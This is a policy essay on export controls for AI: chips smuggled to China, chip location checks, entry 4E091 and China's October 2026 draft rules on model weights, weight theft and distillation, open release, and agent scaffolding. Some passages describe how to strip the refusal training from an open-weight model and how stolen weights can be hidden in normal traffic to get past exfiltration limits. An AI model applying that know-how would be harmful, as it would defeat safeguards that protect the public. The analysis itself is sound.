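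The testimony establishes that smuggling happens, which few people outside Nvidia still doubted, but it does not help estimate how much. Nvidia's supply chain is more complicated than that of a company selling directly to a few laboratories, but simpler than the market for small AI computers, where 300 sellers could each send Russia one parcel. An order for thousands of data-centre chips is worth at least tens of millions of dollars, so the seller can afford to visit the building where the buyer says the chips are.

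### Have the controls held back Chinese AI?

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the large AI clusters it could identify, and China about 15%. The data covered only 10–20% of the world total, and Chinese companies reveal less about their clusters than they used to, so China's true share could be higher. The figures also do not isolate the effect of export controls, because American cloud companies have spent several times as much on data centres as Chinese ones.

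Chinese factories have not filled the gap. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, could produce no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Its best chip at the time, the Ascend 910C, had roughly 80% of the H100's speed, so 200,000 of them would equal about 160,000 H100s. At that rate, Huawei would need almost four years to match the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong. Huawei has been expanding, but Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US official who favours strict controls, forecast in December 2025 that Nvidia would grow faster. He expected Huawei's total computing output to fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4% in 2026.

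Some of Huawei's earlier chips were not fully Chinese either. TSMC made more than two million of their silicon dies, apparently believing the dies were for another customer. The November 2026 rule makes it harder for chip designers in China and some other countries to place such orders through third parties.

Chinese developers have said they are short of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. DeepSeek's paper on its V3.2 model, published in December 2025, attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to training with less computing than its leading American rivals used. Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said a month later that American companies had 10 to 100 times as much computing power, and that serving customers used up most of what his team had. A developer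 whose model has fallen behind has a reason to blame its chips, but the V3.2 paper's explanation is specific and fits what engineers know about how training on more data adds knowledge.

The models are the best evidence that the controls have had a limited effect. The research group Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap was still only months late that year. It might have been smaller or disappeared without the controls, but there is no way to test this. Benchmarks may also understate the gap, because a company with few chips can train one good model and still be unable to run it for millions of customers or carry out many experiments at once.

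Beijing's refusal of 600,000 H200s suggests that a lack of chips may not be crippling Chinese AI, though the government may be accepting slower progress now to guarantee customers for Chinese chipmakers. Helping those chipmakers would be a long-run drawback of the American policy, and BIS acknowledged as early as 2023 that its restrictions might create an opportunity for Chinese suppliers. Selective Availability similarly gave other governments a reason to want their own satellites.

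The controls have probably reduced the quantity of AI that Chinese companies can train and run much more than they have reduced the quality of the best Chinese models. The effect on quantity would have been larger if the controls had covered the H800 and rented chips from the start.

### Efficiency gains

Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with fewer operations. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months. If *C* is the amount needed today, the amount needed after *t* months is

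*C* × 0.5^(*t*/8)

The run that took 100,000 H100s would take 12,500 after two years and about 1,560 after four. After a little under five years, it would fit on the 758 chips that the November rule allows a data centre to rent out without a licence. These gains work against a chip threshold much as differential correction worked against the degraded GPS signal. Even if the government holds the restriction constant, the same restricted part gives better results every year.

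However, the large users benefit from the same discoveries. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of greater efficiency. More people can afford a given capability, and those with the most computing power can reach capabilities that nobody had before. A company with 100,000 chips can use an eightfold gain in efficiency to train a model that would previously have needed 800,000. The leader therefore tends to stay ahead, and controls on chips delay the spread of each capability without preventing it.

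The formula gives a rough idea of how long the delay should be. A developer with a fifth of the leader's computing power, the ratio in the figures above, would need efficiency to improve fivefold to catch up with the leader's present model:

8 × log₂(5) ≈ 19 months

The measured gap of seven months is much shorter. National totals may be misleading, because a Chinese company can devote a larger share of its chips to a single training run. Chinese developers can also rent or smuggle chips that aren't counted in the totals, learn from published research, and train their models on the outputs of American ones. The gap is therefore not a good measure of how much computing power matters.

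Efficiency gains may also help small users less than large ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested past innovations at different scales and found that most of the improvement came from a few that help mainly in very large training runs. If that is right, a restricted developer catches up more slowly than the halving rate implies, and controls on large clusters stay useful for longer.

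These calculations suggest that chip controls can add perhaps a year or two before a particular dangerous capability, such as help with designing a pathogen, becomes available to anyone. They can do more to keep a rival state from having the most capable systems in large numbers, because that rival has to keep up with a leader that is still advancing.

### Location checks

Paperwork cannot show where a chip is a year after its sale. Several members of Congress therefore support the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, which would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reveal diversion.

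The most technical version works by timing a signal. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its circuits and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond, so

distance ≤ 300 km × round-trip time (in milliseconds) / 2

If a server in Singapore gets the reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,500 km away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there. Delaying the reply only makes the chip appear farther away, so a smuggler gains nothing by it. The test is less useful near a border, because a chip in northern Vietnam and one in southern China could give similar times. The test also depends on the key staying secret.

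A chip that does not reply might have been smuggled, but it might also be broken or disconnected for a legitimate reason. The maker can use the missing reply to decide where to send an inspector, and the measure's effectiveness then depends on what the inspector has the power to do.

The bill would let the Commerce Department choose among mechanisms that include this method, inspections and statements by the company. Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version a House committee passed in March 2026 calls for "periodic" inspections. A data centre that knows the date can bring missing chips back, which is why nuclear inspectors sometimes arrive at short notice. The department would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, and would have to do so only "to the maximum extent practicable". The bill is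 not yet law, but as of November, negotiators were considering including it in the annual defence act, whose final text was due in December.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had privately told him tracking was feasible (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. His account is believable, because in December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software that lets customers monitor their chips, including their location. Three companies that develop location technology have also endorsed the bill, Sputnik notes, though they would profit from it.

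### Limits that act without an inspector

Researchers have proposed building limits into AI chips that would take effect automatically, like the cut-off in a satellite receiver, whereas a location check only reports where a chip is. One limit would prevent a chip from working with more than a set number of others, leaving it useful for small jobs but not for training a leading model. Another would require a digital licence that expires after some months, so a smuggled chip would eventually stop working.

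These limits would have an advantage over the receiver cut-off because a handful of companies design nearly all the chips in the H200's class, and nobody can replace one with a program on an ordinary computer. Dozens of companies made receivers, and eventually anyone who could program could write one in software. But an AI chip has no equivalent of speed to measure. A receiver moving at 600 m/s is almost certainly not in a car, whereas the arithmetic in a dangerous training run looks much like the arithmetic in a harmless one. The limit would therefore have to depend on scale or ownership, and only an outside party can confirm ownership.

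Nvidia's main objection, which it made in August 2025, is that hackers and hostile governments would find any "kill switch" or back door built into its chips. This is a serious worry for an expiring licence, because someone who stole the key that signs the licences could keep smuggled chips running, and someone who blocked renewals could shut down data centres that hospitals and banks rely on. The objection is much weaker against a location check, which doesn't need the ability to turn anything off or access to the customer's data. Any added feature can contain a flaw, but data-centre chips already contain secret keys and signed firmware for other purposes.

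Buyers' distrust is harder to fix through engineering. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that there were any. Buyers in India or the Gulf may also hesitate to depend on a chip that sends data to an American company. Supporters reply that location verification could help these buyers get approvals faster and order more chips, since officials now refuse or delay some sales for fear that the chips will be diverted. That trade-off is attractive while no other supplier offers comparable chips in quantity, but it would become less so if Huawei began to export good chips in large numbers.

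A firmware check could work on many chips already in use if their owners install it, but smugglers have no reason to. Limits built into the circuits would apply only to new designs, which take years to develop. Millions of chips without such limits are already in data centres and will remain useful for several years. None of these measures would affect a Chinese company that rents chips in a country where they are allowed, so location checks would have to work alongside the November rule on remote access.

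## Can model weights be controlled like an exported part?

A company that cannot get enough chips to train an advanced model may still obtain one that someone else trained, because a model's weights are a file that can be copied. A developer can delay the spread of a model's capabilities by keeping the weights private. In the best-documented case of 2026, the delay was about five months. Once the weights are published, controlling them has almost no effect.

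### How a file differs from a part

Investigators could work out how many of Iraq's smuggled sensors were missing because a physical part, such as a gyroscope, can be in only one place at a time. Model weights are a file, so a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. The owner may never notice the theft, and each further copy costs almost nothing. Nobody can recall published weights either, because nobody knows who has them.

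Size gives the owner of a large model some protection. If each weight takes up one byte (eight bits), a model with a trillion weights is a one-terabyte file. On a line that carries one gigabit (a billion bits) per second, it takes

8 × 10¹² bits / 10⁹ bits per second = 8,000 seconds

or about 2.2 hours. The table compares three models at that speed and on a line a thousand times slower.

| Model | Weights | File size | Time at 1 gigabit per second | Time at 1 megabit per second |
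|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small recognition model for a drone | 10 million | 10 MB | 0.08 seconds | 80 seconds |
| DeepSeek V3 | 671 billion | 671 GB | 1.5 hours | 62 days |
| Very large language model | 1 trillion | 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 93 days |

Controlling the weights of drone guidance models is hopeless because the recognition model is small enough to email and free ones are already available. YOLOv8s, a free object-recognition model from 2023, has about 11 million weights.

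A large model is cheap to copy but expensive to run. Holding a terabyte of weights in memory takes 13 H100 chips, which in practice means two eight-chip servers, or about $540,000 in total at the price estimated earlier. A criminal group that needs one copy could rent that much hardware. A state that wants to run thousands of copies needs thousands of servers, so chip controls still limit it even if it has the weights.

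### Entry 4E091

In January 2025 the United States tried to license model weights as it licenses other controlled technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added entry 4E091 to the dual-use list. The entry covered the weights of closed models (those whose weights had not been published) trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations in the earlier example was five times this threshold. DeepSeek V3 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, or one twenty-fifth of the threshold, based on its reported chip-hours and the 40% efficiency assumed earlier.

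Companies from the United States and 18 close partners could receive such weights without a licence if they met security conditions. For almost everyone else, the bureau would refuse a licence by default. It reasoned that a terrorist group that got the weights might have the model's abilities permanently, and that further copying would be hard to stop after a single diversion. The rule also applied to weights that foreign companies trained abroad on chips subject to American export controls.

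Three exemptions narrowed the entry considerably:

- Published weights needed no licence, whatever the model could do.
- A company could train a published model further without bringing it under the rule, as long as the extra training stayed within a limit of at least 2 × 10²⁵ operations.
- A closed model needed no licence if its training had taken fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model.

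The last exemption was a sensible answer to foreign availability, since nobody would bother to divert a closed model weaker than one they could download. It also made the threshold rise automatically, without the long arguments that preceded each change to the limits on thermal cameras. But any developer in the world could raise the threshold. If a Chinese company published a model stronger than some closed American ones, those American models would no longer be controlled.

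Because published weights were exempt, an American company could release its best weights to the whole world without a licence, but it needed one to send the same weights to a Brazilian firm, and the bureau would normally refuse it. The bureau accepted this because it judged that the benefits of open-weight models outweighed their risks at the time. Small research groups could study the safety of such models, and small companies had used them to build some of the best translation tools. The bureau also knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

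A threshold set at a fixed number of operations would have become outdated quickly. Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing needed for a given performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a developer in December 2026 would need about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations, far below the threshold, to match a model that took 10²⁶ in January 2025.

The rule was never tested, because the Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce it. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that the rule was still legally in effect a year later. It also found that the decision not to enforce it was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. Morrison Foerster reports that the bureau formally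 removed 4E091 on 19 November 2026, in the same rule that restricted rented chips.

Enforcing the entry would probably have changed less than its wording suggests. A licence requirement applies to lawful transfers, and the bureau thought developers already kept their most advanced closed weights to themselves. The useful part was the security conditions for storing weights abroad, which would not have become compulsory until January 2026.

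### China's draft of October 2026

China's government now faces this question as an exporter, because its companies publish most of the leading open-weight models. On 16 October 2026 the government proposed adding 40 technologies to its catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports, 23 of them related to AI. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on the state's key sensitive data. It would do the same for AI agents that serve national defence, core government work or key information infrastructure.

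The draft treats a model differently depending on where it runs. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through programming interfaces, which let a customer's software send questions to a model on the developer's computers. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), an account linked to the state broadcaster said that websites and phone apps would also be exempt, even if the model behind them was restricted. A company in Brazil could therefore use a restricted Chinese model online but would need permission to install it on its own servers.

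According to AsiaOne, technology already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt, and future open-source exports would get simpler licensing. On 22 October the same state-linked account announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas. Officials can therefore look at a model before it is published, which is the last moment when a control can work. The American rule let the developer decide whether to publish.

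It is not clear how often China will refuse. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision as routine management that isn't aimed at any country. A consultant quoted in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) stressed that an export control is usually not a ban, though the duty to register applied immediately. Public comments were due by 15 November, with a final list to follow. The quick registration of DeepSeek and MiniMax suggests that, for now, the government would rather oversee open releases than end them.

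### Theft

Closed weights can spread by theft, though most of the documented cases are minor. In 2023 Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted the weights publicly. The French company Mistral shared a model in confidence, and an employee of one of its customers leaked it in January 2024. Both leaks were diversions in the export-control sense, because the person who passed on the weights either had lawful access or got the file from someone who did.

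Spies have stolen AI technology other than model weights. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and supercomputers while he was working with Chinese companies. In testimony to Congress that April, Yusuf Mahmood described a state-backed Chinese campaign to extract and steal American AI technology, and said it had taken trade secrets, capabilities and hardware. This is good evidence of motive and effort, but it doesn't establish that any state has stolen the weights of a leading model. A competent thief might go unnoticed, because copying weights leaves the originals in place.

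The most distinctive defence relies on the weights being a very large file. When Anthropic introduced stricter security for its most capable models in May 2025, it included limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. Slowing a line from one gigabit to one megabit per second would stretch the theft of a terabyte from 2.2 hours to 93 days, giving security staff time to notice. The limit would barely affect ordinary customers, because a 300-word answer takes up only about two kilobytes. But a popular service may send out 500 million such answers, or a terabyte of text, in days or weeks, so a patient thief could hide the weights in normal traffic.

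Anthropic designed these measures to stop criminals, terrorists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that specifically target the company. RAND had concluded in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that protection against the most capable states would take years of further investment. Google DeepMind's safety framework calls for tighter security as models become more capable, but in 2025 the company warned that one developer's precautions achieve much less if others do not take them. Gyroscope controls also depend on suppliers cooperating, but the problem is worse for weights because they can be copied, so a single careless holder can supply everyone, while a careless gyroscope supplier loses only some stock.

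### Training on another model's outputs

A rival can also copy some of what a model does without obtaining its weights. It sends the model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. Engineers call this distillation and routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is over using it on a competitor's model in violation of the terms of service.

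Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* notes that OpenAI, Google and xAI have reported similar attacks. These reports are worth taking seriously because several companies describe the same pattern and Anthropic's figures are specific, though the companies have an interest in attributing their rivals' success to such attacks.

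It is harder to tell how much the copying helped. If we assume each exchange yielded 2,000 tokens (fragments of words), 16 million exchanges would yield 32 billion, about 0.2% of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek trained V3. Distillation therefore cannot have replaced ordinary training, but it can still matter a great deal, because a small set of well-chosen examples late in training can teach a model to write code or reason step by step. Some copying also happens without fraud. DeepSeek has said that web pages in V3's training data contained answers from OpenAI's models, and that it did not add those answers on purpose.

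Developers can make copying harder by checking who their customers are, looking for accounts that ask coordinated questions, limiting how much each account may ask, and hiding the model's intermediate reasoning. But a model that gives useful answers to customers also gives them to a rival posing as one. Export law has barely addressed this kind of copying. Entry 4E091 and China's draft both cover the weights file, but neither adds restrictions on the online access a rival can use to imitate the model.

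### Open release

Publishing model weights spreads more capability than theft or distillation, and it is legal. Anyone who downloads the weights can change them, and can undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. In a joint report on Chinese models with the House Select Committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) put the cost of removing the safeguards from one leading model at a few thousand dollars of computing. A developer can correct or withdraw a model it runs on its own servers, but not copies that others have downloaded.

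Licence terms have not kept published weights out of military hands. Meta's terms for Llama 2 forbade military use, but Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some at institutes under the army's main research academy, had used the model to build ChatBIT, a tool for military intelligence and planning. Meta called the use unauthorised but had no way to stop it. Chinese arms makers now have capable domestic models as well. In February 2025 the state-owned company Norinco presented the P60, a military vehicle that runs on DeepSeek's technology and can drive itself. A research paper and a product launch show interest and access, but they are little evidence of how well either system would perform in war. The congressional report has an annex on links between Zhipu, another Chinese developer, and the Chinese military's cyber force.

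The chairmen of the two committees worried mainly about use inside the United States. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers to help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimated that replacing one embedded in a larger system could take six months. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that neither company had paid a Chinese developer. This trade would therefore not appear in customs or payment records.

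The chairmen compared the models to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove. Weights are worse in that a company can adapt and rename a model until its origin is hard to trace. But they are much better in that a model on an American server keeps working whatever the Chinese government decides. The data also stays in the United States, so the committees accepted that the risk of sending it to China is substantially lower. The remaining risks are hidden flaws that ordinary tests miss and reliance on China for the next version.

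*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairmen want to bar Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open-weight alternatives. The ban is practical because the government can check its own contractors. Building up the alternatives poses a dilemma, because China's developers and armed forces could download an American open-weight model as easily as Airbnb downloaded Qwen.

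### How far behind are open-weight models?

The value of keeping weights private depends on how soon someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model. Epoch AI estimated in late 2024 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about a year. In October 2025, using a different measure, it put the average gap at about three months. The seven-month gap between Chinese and American models is a related measure. The methods differ too much for these figures to show a trend, but all imply a delay of about a year or less.

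In September 2026, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer found that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber attacks by itself about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview's developer had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government laboratory, called Zhipu's model the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. The chairmen concluded that nobody can still assume Chinese models are "safely six months behind" in such fields. Their example seems consistent with a gap of about five months, so it casts more doubt on whether the gap is safe than on how long it is.

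CNAS (2026), the Washington think tank that estimated chip smuggling, argues for judging Chinese systems by what they can do as well as by how far behind they are. This is clearly right for crime and terrorism. A gang that attacks a hospital's computers needs a model good enough to find a weakness in them, whether or not a better model exists elsewhere. The gap matters more between states, because each side also uses its best models to work on its defences.

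### The case for withholding, and its limits

Five months may be long enough to be useful, but only if someone uses the time. A developer that finds its model can break into common software can give defenders access first, so they can repair the worst flaws before an equally capable model is public. The delay helps much less against biological weapons, because protection depends on measures such as vaccines and stockpiles, which usually take longer than five months to prepare.

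Withholding the weights of American models also has drawbacks, even when it succeeds in keeping a capability scarce. Outside researchers cannot examine a closed model's weights, small companies cannot adapt it, and customers who want to run a model on their own servers turn to Chinese suppliers. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* adds that cheap open models help Chinese factories and robot makers gather data from real use, which chip controls do little to prevent.

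A reasonable policy follows from the third exemption in 4E091. Publishing a model no more capable than the best one already available adds little danger, so governments have little reason to restrict it. American companies could compete for customers like Airbnb at that level. A model well ahead of that level permanently gives everyone a new capability once it is published, so it deserves as much scrutiny before release as a weapon's rarest part. Testing specific abilities, such as hacking, would be a better way to decide whether to restrict a model than counting training operations.

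Such a policy would work only as long as the leading developers in both countries followed it. If American companies withheld a dangerous capability and Zhipu published it five months later, the American decision would have delayed public access by only those five months. The final version of China's October rules may therefore do more than any American rule to determine how long dangerous capabilities are kept from the public.

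## Can agent scaffolding be controlled?

A downloaded model only turns text into more text. It needs agent scaffolding, also called a harness, to search files, run programs or finish a task with many steps. A good scaffold can multiply a model's score on some tests. But controlling scaffolding as a separate component is close to hopeless, because the essential code is short, public and the same for harmless and harmful work. The equipment, private data and experience needed to apply scaffolding to a hard problem may stay scarce for longer.

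### How a scaffold works

By the definition in *MedicalHarness* (2026), a scaffold controls what the model sees, how the computer carries out the model's actions, and when the run ends. Suppose a school has daily rainfall records from 2016 to 2025 in 120 monthly files and wants to know which month was the wettest. An agent could proceed like this:

1. The scaffold sends the model the question, along with instructions describing the tools it may request. One lists files, one runs a program and one submits an answer.
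2. The model replies with a request to list the files. The scaffold does so, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. This loop continues until the model submits an answer or uses up its allowance of, say, 50 calls.
3. The model writes a short program to add up each month's rain. The scaffold runs it and returns an error message, because some files contain the word "trace" instead of a number. The model corrects the program.
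4. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. The scaffold therefore keeps a file of useful notes, such as that the 2019 records are in inches, and replaces the oldest part of the conversation with a summary.
5. The scaffold checks the number of days. Ten years with three leap days have 3,653, but the program counted 3,622. The model looks for a missing month of 31 days and finds a file with a misspelt name.
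6. A second copy of the model repeats the calculation from scratch, and the scaffold accepts the answer only if the two agree.

Many scaffolds omit the last three steps. METR (2026), an American organisation that measures what AI agents can do, uses one that takes an action, returns the result to the model and repeats. In its more elaborate scaffold, one copy of the model suggests a strategy, several propose actions and several more rate the proposals. The scaffold then carries out the highest-rated action.

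### What scaffolding adds

The most striking recent measurements come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. The score compares the number of moves a model needs with the number people need. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a scaffold adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. The table shows similar gaps for other models. The GPT-5.6 Sol scores are for the public games, which anyone can study in advance.

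| Model | Standard scaffold | Other scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's memory settings | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with the Schema scaffold | 13.3% | 95.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, with the adapted scaffold | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, with an adapted scaffold | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, with the adapted scaffold | 70.3% | 100% |

Memory explains much of the difference. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the standard scaffold discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The model also lost its oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old material tripled the score and cut the amount of text the model produced to a sixth.

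The adapted scaffold for GPT-6 Astra also keeps the model's reasoning and summarises long conversations, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard scaffold keeps only the notes the model chooses to write. OpenAI trains its models to use their earlier reasoning, so part of the 30-point gap for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from taking that memory away.

Schema does more than restore memory. It has the model write each game's rules as a program, test that program against past moves and use it to plan, as Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The 95.4% score is somewhat inflated, because the team reran any game that scored below 80 with more reasoning and kept the better result, but the increase from 13.3% is far too large for reruns alone to explain.

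The choice of scaffold has a smaller but still substantial effect on ordinary computer work. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, gave five models the same 63 difficult command-line tasks in several scaffolds. Claude Opus 5 completed between 19 and 36 of them, depending on the scaffold, and GPT-6 Astra between 31 and 38. Claude did better than GPT in one of the four scaffolds that both models used and worse in the other three.

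The failures often had mundane causes. One scaffold had no default time limit on commands, so a command that never finished left the agent waiting forever. Another ended the run when a model repeated a faulty request, which left the model no chance to fix it. Models started nearly all the repairs, but they could do so only if the scaffold showed them the error.

Once a scaffold avoids such faults, further refinement seems to add little. METR found that its general-purpose scaffolds did as well on long tasks as Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI optimise for their own models. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compared three scaffolds on AI research tasks and found that the best scores were nearly equal and the models ranked in the same order in all three.

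### Do better models need it less?

A survey, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), seems to show that the gains from scaffolding are shrinking. On a software repair test, GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored between 23.2% and 38.8% depending on the scaffold. Two later Claude models scored between 73.2% and 77.6%. The spread fell from 15.6 percentage points to 4.4.

The change is much smaller when measured by failures. The best scaffold cut GPT-4o's failures from 76.8% to 61.2%, a reduction of 20%. For the Claude models, failures fell from 26.8% to 22.4%, a reduction of 16%, though part of that may be due to the difference between the two models. On a harder software test, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code.

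Scaffolding probably matters most for tasks a model can only just do. In the tests by Li and colleagues, the weakest model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, gained little from a change of scaffold because it failed nearly everything. As models improve, the tasks that depend on the scaffold shift from easy ones to harder ones.

The speed of model progress is a bigger problem for a government that wants to deny someone good scaffolding. On private games with the standard scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. A user without a good scaffold could have gained more than 50 points by waiting two months for the next model.

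### The five conditions

A model cannot act without some scaffolding (a loop and tools), but no particular scaffold is necessary. The core of mini-SWE-agent, a free program for repairing software, is about 100 lines long. With Claude Opus 4.5, it scored 76.8% in the survey's comparison, compared with 77.6% for the far larger OpenHands framework.

Many people in many countries make agent scaffolds, and they often give their work away. Faisal notes that all the winning entries in the 2026 ARC competitions are open source and run offline. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that ran an open-weight Chinese model in the Codex scaffold on a single graphics card. The entry scored 75.56 on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard.

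Scaffolding also has no useful property to measure. A user could turn the rainfall agent into one that searches a company's network for weaknesses by changing the question and adding some tools, while leaving the loop, memory and checks as they are. The company's own security staff might run the same program, so no one could tell from the code whether the user had permission.

Diversion of agent scaffolding would be invisible because the code is so small. At about 40 characters a line, 100 lines take up 4 kilobytes, which a one-megabit-per-second connection transmits in about 0.03 seconds. The same connection would need 93 days to transmit a terabyte of model weights. Limits on data transfer, which give a model's owner time to notice a theft of weights, therefore don't help with scaffolding.

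A programmer or a current coding model can write a substitute for the agent loop from a description within hours. Models also make their own tools. When ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra a place to run code, the model wrote a maze solver for one game, then added programs that handled combat and predicted the movements of patrols. A ban on distributing such tools would not keep them from a model that can write its own.

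### Published software and the encryption dispute

American export law would be an obstacle to controlling scaffolding even if it met the conditions. The Export Administration Regulations do not cover most software that its owner has made public, such as by posting it on an open website, without restricting further distribution. They do cover unpublished scaffolds, but they set no performance threshold for general agent software, so an exporter normally needs a licence only for an embargoed country or a forbidden buyer or use.

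The government's longest fight over published software concerned encryption, which it treated as a munition until 1996. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann wrote PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years and dropped the case without charges. During the investigation, MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, because the rules restricted software on a disk but not on paper. Volunteers in Europe later rebuilt a newer version of the program by scanning its printed source code.

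Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish an encryption program. A federal court ruled in 1996 that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. In January 2000 the government let people post encryption source code as long as they notified officials. In April another appeals court held that source code is protected speech, but that the government may still regulate what the code does if it has strong enough reasons. Courts have not settled how strong those reasons must be.

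Encryption was in one respect easier to control than scaffolding, because key length provided a natural threshold. Companies could generally export products with keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) possible values, and each extra bit doubles that number. In 1997 a student using about 250 workstations found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. A 56-bit key would have taken the same machines 2¹⁶ (about 65,000) times as long. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 foreign countries, so a buyer who wanted a longer key could get one from a foreign supplier.

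The encryption controls did delay strong encryption in ordinary browsers and office software, which helped intelligence agencies because most people use whatever their software provides. That benefit has no clear equivalent for AI agents. Slowing their adoption by ordinary businesses would not stop a criminal group from deliberately downloading a scaffold. The encryption controls also left a lasting flaw. In 2015, researchers found that many websites and browsers still accepted the old export-grade keys, which let attackers break into their connections.

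The exemption for published software has exceptions. A 2020 rule requires a licence to post certain files that direct a machine to make the main part of a gun. The government could write a similar exception for scaffolds built for a narrow criminal purpose, such as attacking power stations. Prosecutors could then charge an American who posted one, but the rule would not remove copies from servers abroad.

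### What open-source autopilots did

The autopilot of a small drone is also a short loop that joins parts together. Hundreds of times a second, it reads the gyroscopes and accelerometers, predicts the aircraft's position and tilt, and adjusts the motors. It corrects the prediction whenever a satellite fix arrives. If the prediction is typically wrong by 3 m and the fix by 4 m, and the errors are independent, the best weighted average is wrong by

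1 / √(1/3² + 1/4²) = 2.4 m

which is better than either source alone. Together with the bias correction described earlier, this lets parts far below the export thresholds keep an aircraft stable and on course.

Hobbyists and students wrote this software and gave it away. ArduPilot grew out of DIY Drones, an online community that the magazine editor Chris Anderson founded in 2007, and researchers at ETH Zurich started a rival, PX4. Farmers, surveyors and rescue teams now use both. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with 117 drones that reportedly ran ArduPilot. ArduPilot's developers promise not to knowingly help anyone turn it into a weapon, but they cannot control what people do with a copy.

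In 1995 Gormley and McMahon argued that the difficulty of combining parts into a reliable weapon was holding many countries back. For small, slow drones, free autopilots removed much of that difficulty within about 15 years. Controls on accurate gyroscopes and fast receivers could not prevent this, because the software worked with cheap parts that needed no licence.

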